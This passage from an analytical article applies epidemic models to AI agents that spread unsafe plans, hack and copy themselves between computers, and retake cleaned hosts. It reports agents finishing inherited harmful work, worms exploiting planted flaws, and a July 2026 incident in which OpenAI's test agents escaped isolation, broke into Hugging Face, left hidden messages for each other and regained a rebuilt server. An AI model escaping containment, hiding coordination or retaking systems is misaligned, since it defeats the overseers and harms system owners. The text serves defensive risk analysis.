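The Tencent team tested one step of the process, whether an agent continues an unsafe plan inherited from another agent. They built 20 workplace scenarios and ran each in three ways: as a normal task, as a direct request for a harmful action, and as unfinished work in which another model had already prepared the harmful action. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

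| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts harmful work can therefore be quite likely to finish it. In the Tencent model, R0 is the number of handoffs an infected session makes before it recovers, multiplied by the probability that the recipient adopts the plan. If the last column approximates that probability, R0 exceeds 1 when each infected session makes slightly more than one handoff for Qwen, or more than 2.5 for GLM-5.3 Flash.

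The team didn't measure how many handoffs occur in practice, how quickly sessions recover, whether affected agents spread the plan further, or R0. The normal tasks also can't show how often unsafe behavior starts spontaneously, because with only 20 tasks per model, even zero harmful runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.

The harmless runs also can't be used to estimate recovery. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek V4 Flash was given only part of the unsafe work. It did nothing harmful in 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. Counting these runs as recoveries would make the recovery rate γ look much higher than the evidence supports.

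Operators also need to check isolation, because an infected session in its own container may still be able to reach others. The team found that mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, placed separate containers on a shared network by default, and they passed three test messages between containers. Turning off the receiving container's network access blocked the messages.

### A cure that spreads between agents

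*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that gives agents temporary immunity. In the simulation, agents keep small albums of images and share them in conversation. The attacker alters an image so that agents are especially likely to select it and produce harmful output. When one of a few defender agents detects such an image, it creates a harmless version that agents are even more likely to select, and this version spreads the same way the harmful one does.

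With four defenders among 128 agents, at most about 3% of agents were infected at round 50, compared with 94–99% without the defense. The cure came too late to prevent most infections, since 84–92% of agents had already caught the harmful image by round 32, so it mainly cleaned infected agents and protected them afterward.

An agent loses this protection when the cure drops out of its album, so the process resembles SIRS. Agents with smaller albums discard both the harmful image and the cure sooner, which raises γ and ω together. The researchers proved that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image reinfects cured ones. But the proof's equations don't let cured agents become susceptible again, so they don't cover agents that lose the cure.

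The researchers also tested a new attack based on the cure. They released it in round 65, after the first outbreak, and it caused a second wave with a much lower peak. Some agents apparently resisted the new version too. All these results come from one simulation that used an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the researchers expect the defense to need changes elsewhere.

In Cowpox, infected agents recover faster as more agents carry the cure. A standard SIRS model would miss this because its removal rate is constant. An extra term, κRI, can represent it by moving agents from I to R, where κ measures how readily the cure spreads. The same term would suit the recoveries in *Mind Viruses*, where warned agents talked infected ones out of their instructions.

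## Computers that a hacking AI agent could take again

SIR suits a worm that has only one way into a computer, because one patch can permanently protect the computer from it. An AI agent that can look for other ways in may return through one that the patch left open. In 2026, two research teams showed that AI agents can break into computers and set up working copies of themselves there. Neither team's main experiments included a cleaned or patched computer, so the rate at which agents regain computers they have lost is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI regained the use of a server within two days of its being rebuilt.

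For most hacked computers, SIRS with an immunizing share q below 1 is a better starting point than SIS or SIR, but computers that an agent rents need a different model.

### Two demonstrations of self-copying agents

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a second computer and install a working language model on it. The target ran a web application with one deliberate, easily exploited flaw and no defenses. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

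| Model directing the attack | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a model. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, including 77 of Qwen3.5-122B's 124 runs.

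The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Several stronger models have come out since, so current models can probably do better against the same target than the table shows.

The copies could also attack. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. But each target had only one flaw, so the study can't show whether an agent would find another way in after that flaw was patched.

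Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a wider variety of targets. They built a worm around an openly available model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU, the type of processor most AI models need. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. The network contained Linux and Windows machines and simulated smart devices, with weaknesses ranging from well-known software flaws to default passwords.

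On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 hosts, gained administrator control of 23.1 (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the exploited share as 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 hosts whose weakness the worm had correctly identified.

Only 44% of individual attempts gained administrator control, but different copies of the worm could retry the same host. The worm still failed to take some hosts all week, and Guan and colleagues attribute the slowing spread partly to these difficult targets. The number of hosts the worm controlled grew roughly linearly at first, whereas SIS and SIR both predict exponential early growth, so these runs don't provide a reliable infection rate β for either model.

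Real networks should be harder to attack than the one in the test, where every host had at least one planted weakness, had no security software, and could reach all the others.

Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies of the worm can retake hosts that defenders have cleaned. The worm's design makes this plausible, but nobody cleaned a host in the main experiments.

### How many times an agent takes the same host

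Suppose defenders evict an agent and close the route it used. Let s be the probability that another usable route remains. Eviction then protects the host with probability 1 − s, so the immunizing share is

q = 1 − s

If a worm can use only one exploit, s = 0 after a patch, and the model is SIR if the protection lasts. If another way in always remains, s = 1 and the model is SIS.

If s is the same after every eviction and the agent always retries, it takes the host once, then a second time with probability s, a third time with probability s², and so on. The average number of times is

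1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

The average number of evictions is 1.25 for s = 0.2 and 10 for s = 0.9. It rises steeply as s approaches 1, so a defender who lowers s from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average.

The general model gives the corresponding total for a whole outbreak. With no return of protected hosts (ω = 0), dividing the equation for S by the equation for R gives

dS/dR = (s − R0 × S) / (1 − s)

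Solving this from S = 1 and R = 0, and setting S to 1 − R at the end, when no host is infected, gives

1 − R = s/R0 + (1 − s/R0) × exp(−R0 × R/(1 − s))

Only a share 1 − s of evictions protect the host, so each host is infected R/(1 − s) times on average. The last column below uses R0 = 3.

| Chance that another route remains (s) | Times the agent takes a host it always retries | Infections per 100 hosts in the outbreak |
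|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 113 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 166 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 700 |

At s = 0.9, each host averages seven infections rather than ten because the outbreak dies out before the agent has retried every host. Each infection lasts ten days, so the average host spends 70 days under the agent's control, compared with 9.4 days in SIR.

A constant s is a strong assumption, because defenders may run out of routes to close. Suppose a host has five routes, and each cleanup closes the one the agent used and closes each of the others with probability 0.8. The chance that at least one of the other four stays open after the first cleanup is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If s stayed at 59%, the agent would take the host 2.4 times on average. But s falls because fewer routes are open at each later cleanup, so the true average is 1.6.

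Differences between hosts have the opposite effect. If half of the hosts have an s of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average s is 0.5, which would give two infections per host. The true average is 5.6, because the agent takes each host in the badly protected half ten times on average. An analyst should therefore estimate s separately for different kinds of host, which is also why the website reinfection data had to be modeled with a mixture.

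The value of s also doesn't determine how soon the agent returns, because a host with an open route is susceptible, but the agent still has to find the route and use it successfully. Failed attempts lower the force of infection but don't change q.

### New ways into protected hosts

The protection a computer gains when the agent is evicted ends when the agent has a new way in. Someone may discover another flaw in the computer's software, an employee may reuse a password that the agent stole elsewhere, or an administrator may restore an old system image. The return rate ω is the combined rate of these events.

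AI agents can exploit new flaws soon after they are published. Guan and colleagues included three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. When given the public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A computer therefore gets only weak protection from having a flaw that is newer than the model's training.

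A new flaw leads to reinfection only if the agent arrives before the patch. Suppose a new route into a host opens every 180 days on average, an agent needs five days on average to exploit an open route, and the owner needs ten days on average to patch it. If both happen at constant rates, the agent comes first with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3

The host would then be reinfected about every 270 days. If the owner patched within a day on average, the probability would fall to 1/6 and the interval would rise to about three years. An analyst can model this either by adding patching of susceptible hosts, as described earlier, or by using an ω that counts only the routes the agent reaches before the owner patches them. Doing both would count the patching twice.

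A constant ω also assumes that hosts lose their protection one by one. A flaw in widely used software can expose many at once.

In the illustrative SIR outbreak, 94% of hosts end up protected and 6% remain susceptible. If a new flaw suddenly exposed 70% of the protected hosts, 72% of all hosts would be susceptible, and each infection would cause about 2.2 others at first. A new outbreak could start immediately, rather than after the 11 months calculated earlier for protection that lapses gradually.

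An analyst can represent such flaws as occasional jumps of hosts from R to S, in addition to a steady ω.

### The server that OpenAI's agents regained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also repeatedly gained control of a server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages to the test machines. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company cleaned this server and then lost control of it again.

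| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online with the known routes closed |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet, which the test environment was supposed to prevent |
| July 13, 08:46 | Agents regain administrator rights through a different flaw |
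| July 19 | Agents from another model gain administrator rights with key material left on the server |
| July 20 | OpenAI deletes the agents' administrator accounts and cuts the test environment off from the server |

The rebuild seems to have removed the infection. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI attested that the switch to a fresh server erased the messages agents had been leaving for each other. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they used "a completely different mechanism". A leftover infection would be more likely to resume in its old form.

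How long reinfection took depends on what counts as an infection. Agents regained internet access 47 hours after the rebuilt server went online, but needed more than seven days to regain administrator rights. The server had little exposure for part of those 47 hours, because OpenAI didn't restart its hacking tests until July 7. The agents regained internet access within about a day of that restart.

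The server had one continuous infection from July 13 to July 20 by the definitions used here, so the entry on July 19 should not count as another reinfection. Nobody had removed anything in between, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the takeover of July 13. The later agents used what the earlier ones had left behind.

Closing the known routes left at least one other open, so in the notation above this removal did not protect the host. The value of s can't be estimated from a single case, and this one is known largely because the cleanup failed. Companies have less reason to publish a detailed report about a server that stayed clean.

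The conditions were also unusually favorable to the agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them after the rebuild, and the test environment gave them access to the package server so they could install software. The agents didn't need to spread to reach the server and didn't copy their weights onto it. The incident is therefore evidence about whether capable agents can find another route, but not about how fast a self-copying agent would spread between companies.

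### Hugging Face after the agents lost access

Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on July 13. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

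None of these reports describes the agents getting back in. OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13, and OpenAI didn't begin to stop the hacking tests until July 19. The agents seem to have had six days to return and didn't, as SIR would predict.

But few agents may have been trying. METR found that a large fraction of those on the message board stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, more than a day before the lockout. They included all 11 agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why they stopped. At least one major coordinator had also apparently lost interest, because the agents it sent into Hugging Face's systems had not found what it was looking for.

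Some of the remaining agents noticed the lockout. One told the others that a stolen credential no longer worked. Another saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. METR's investigation covered only events up to July 13, so it doesn't show whether that agent tried again.

The lack of a second break-in could therefore be due to a low s or a lack of attackers. The same problem arose with the KV-botnet routers after the FBI's cleanup. Measuring s would require testing whether capable agents could still get into the repaired systems.

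### Memory, repairs and monitoring

An agent's memory can make the second attack easier than the first. Copies of the worm built by Guan and colleagues shared stolen passwords and information about remaining targets. Cleaning one host doesn't delete the information about it stored on other hosts, so the agent could skip much of the search when it returns.

Training can also preserve knowledge through a cleanup. OpenAI reported that the agents behind the new message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier one and internet access existed. Erasing the server's files could not remove anything the model had learned from them. OpenAI didn't test how much this experience helped, and the agents might have found a new mechanism without it.

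If an agent remembers the hosts it has taken, the force of infection is higher on those hosts after cleanup than on hosts it has never seen. If this effect is stronger than the effect of repairs, the leaky model with ε above 1 would fit better than SIS.

Defenders also learn from an infection, and they can use AI to search for the routes they missed. After the incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for flaws in important systems. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It had to run an open model on its own machines because commercial models would not process the attack data.

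Faster analysis helps only if it leads to repairs. In the example with five routes, raising the chance of catching each remaining route from 80% to 95% lowers s after the first cleanup from 59% to 19%. No published study has measured how much AI-assisted repair lowers s after a real eviction. AI could help either side more, since an agent that finds flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker too.

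Defenders can also watch a recovered host more closely. If the first infection lasts ten days and every later one lasts a day, a host with s = 0.9 is infected for an average of 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 days in total, rather than 100. The agent would still take it ten times on average, but would have much less time to use it. Modeling this requires a separate removal rate for reinfections.

Closer monitoring doesn't always work this well. The agents held administrator rights on OpenAI's package server for about nine days the first time. After the server was rebuilt, they took it over again and held those rights for about seven days.

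Hardware requirements also limit which computers an agent could take again. The agents that Air and colleagues tested could copy themselves only to machines with large GPUs, and few servers on the internet have them. The researchers think finding suitable servers that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built could also take other machines. Only five of its 33 targets counted as GPU hosts, and copies on the rest sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. This suggests evicting the agent from GPU hosts first, since copies on the other machines can't plan attacks without them.

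The main experiments didn't test that strategy. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of GPUs, which stayed available no matter which hosts the worm controlled. In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the targets, the worm set up a new working model in 69% of 32 attempts. A defender would therefore have to clean the GPU hosts faster than the worm could acquire new ones.

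### Which model fits which host

The table combines this evidence with the earlier findings on cleanup. Most entries about AI agents are inferences, because the reinfection studies covered simpler attacks.

| Host | Starting model after eviction | Basis in data | Based on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home device | SIS after a reboot alone; otherwise a mixture of exposed and protected devices | Mirai tests and follow-up of customers | That an agent would find more routes than Mirai |
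| Managed server | SIRS with q = 1 − s | OpenAI's server and the studies of hijacked websites | The values of s and ω for agents |
| Cloud instance rebuilt from an image | SIS with an unrepaired image; SIRS with a repaired one | One rebuilt server at OpenAI | The effect of automatic rebuilding on spread |
| Stolen account | SIRS | Revoked credentials in the Hugging Face incident | How often an account becomes exposed again |
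| Rented computer | New hosts entering and leaving | Rental prices only | The whole structure |

**Home devices** rarely have the hardware for a capable model, but an agent can use them to reach other machines. If a device is exposed to the internet and is only rebooted, s is close to 1. The low reinfection rate among customers who had Mirai infections may not apply to an agent, which could also attack from an infected computer inside the home.

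**Managed servers** have staff who can investigate an intrusion and close several routes at once. These servers also run more software and hold more passwords than a camera does, so an agent has more places to look for a way back in. Attackers retook 12% of hijacked websites within 30 days, so professional hosting doesn't guarantee a low s. But those attackers may not have searched each site as persistently as an agent could.

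**Cloud instances** are virtual machines that a company can delete and recreate automatically. Rebuilding them from an unrepaired image leaves them as vulnerable as before, but it can still end an outbreak by shortening infections. At the illustrative rates of β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, replacing each instance every four days on average raises the total removal rate to 0.35 per day and lowers R0 to 0.86. Replacing instances every ten days leaves R0 at 1.5, so the agent can persist.

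**Stolen accounts** can give an agent computing power or access to data even if the software has no flaws. One agent in the July incident found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. A revoked credential never works again, but the user may expose its replacement in the same way, which contributes to ω. Revocation also fails if the agent can issue itself new credentials, as it could on OpenAI's server after July 13. The account then counts as recovered only after the defender replaces the key that the server uses to approve credentials.

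**Rented computers** are available to an agent that has money and an account the provider accepts, even if the machines have no vulnerabilities. When the provider shuts one down, the agent can rent another elsewhere. Patching the old machine doesn't prevent this, and the agent doesn't use up a fixed group of susceptible hosts.

Let A be the number of machines the agent is renting, a the number it adds per day, and γ the rate at which providers shut them down. Then

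dA/dt = a − γA

and the number settles at a/γ. An agent that rents five machines a day and keeps each for ten days on average would have 50. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so 50 machines with one GPU each would cost $1,200 to $2,400 a day.

The agent's budget limits a, unless the machines earn money. If each machine pays for b new ones per day, the equation becomes

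dA/dt = (b − γ)A

The number of machines then grows exponentially when b is larger than γ and shrinks when it is smaller. With γ at 0.1 per day, each machine would have to pay for more than one new machine during its ten days for the number to grow. Growth could continue until the agent ran out of profitable work or providers willing to rent to it. Neither study tested whether an agent could earn this much, since the researchers supplied all the computers.

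Providers can respond by shutting machines down faster, which raises γ, or by checking customers' identities and payments more strictly, which lowers a or b. Sharing information about closed accounts matters because one provider may accept an agent that another has banned.
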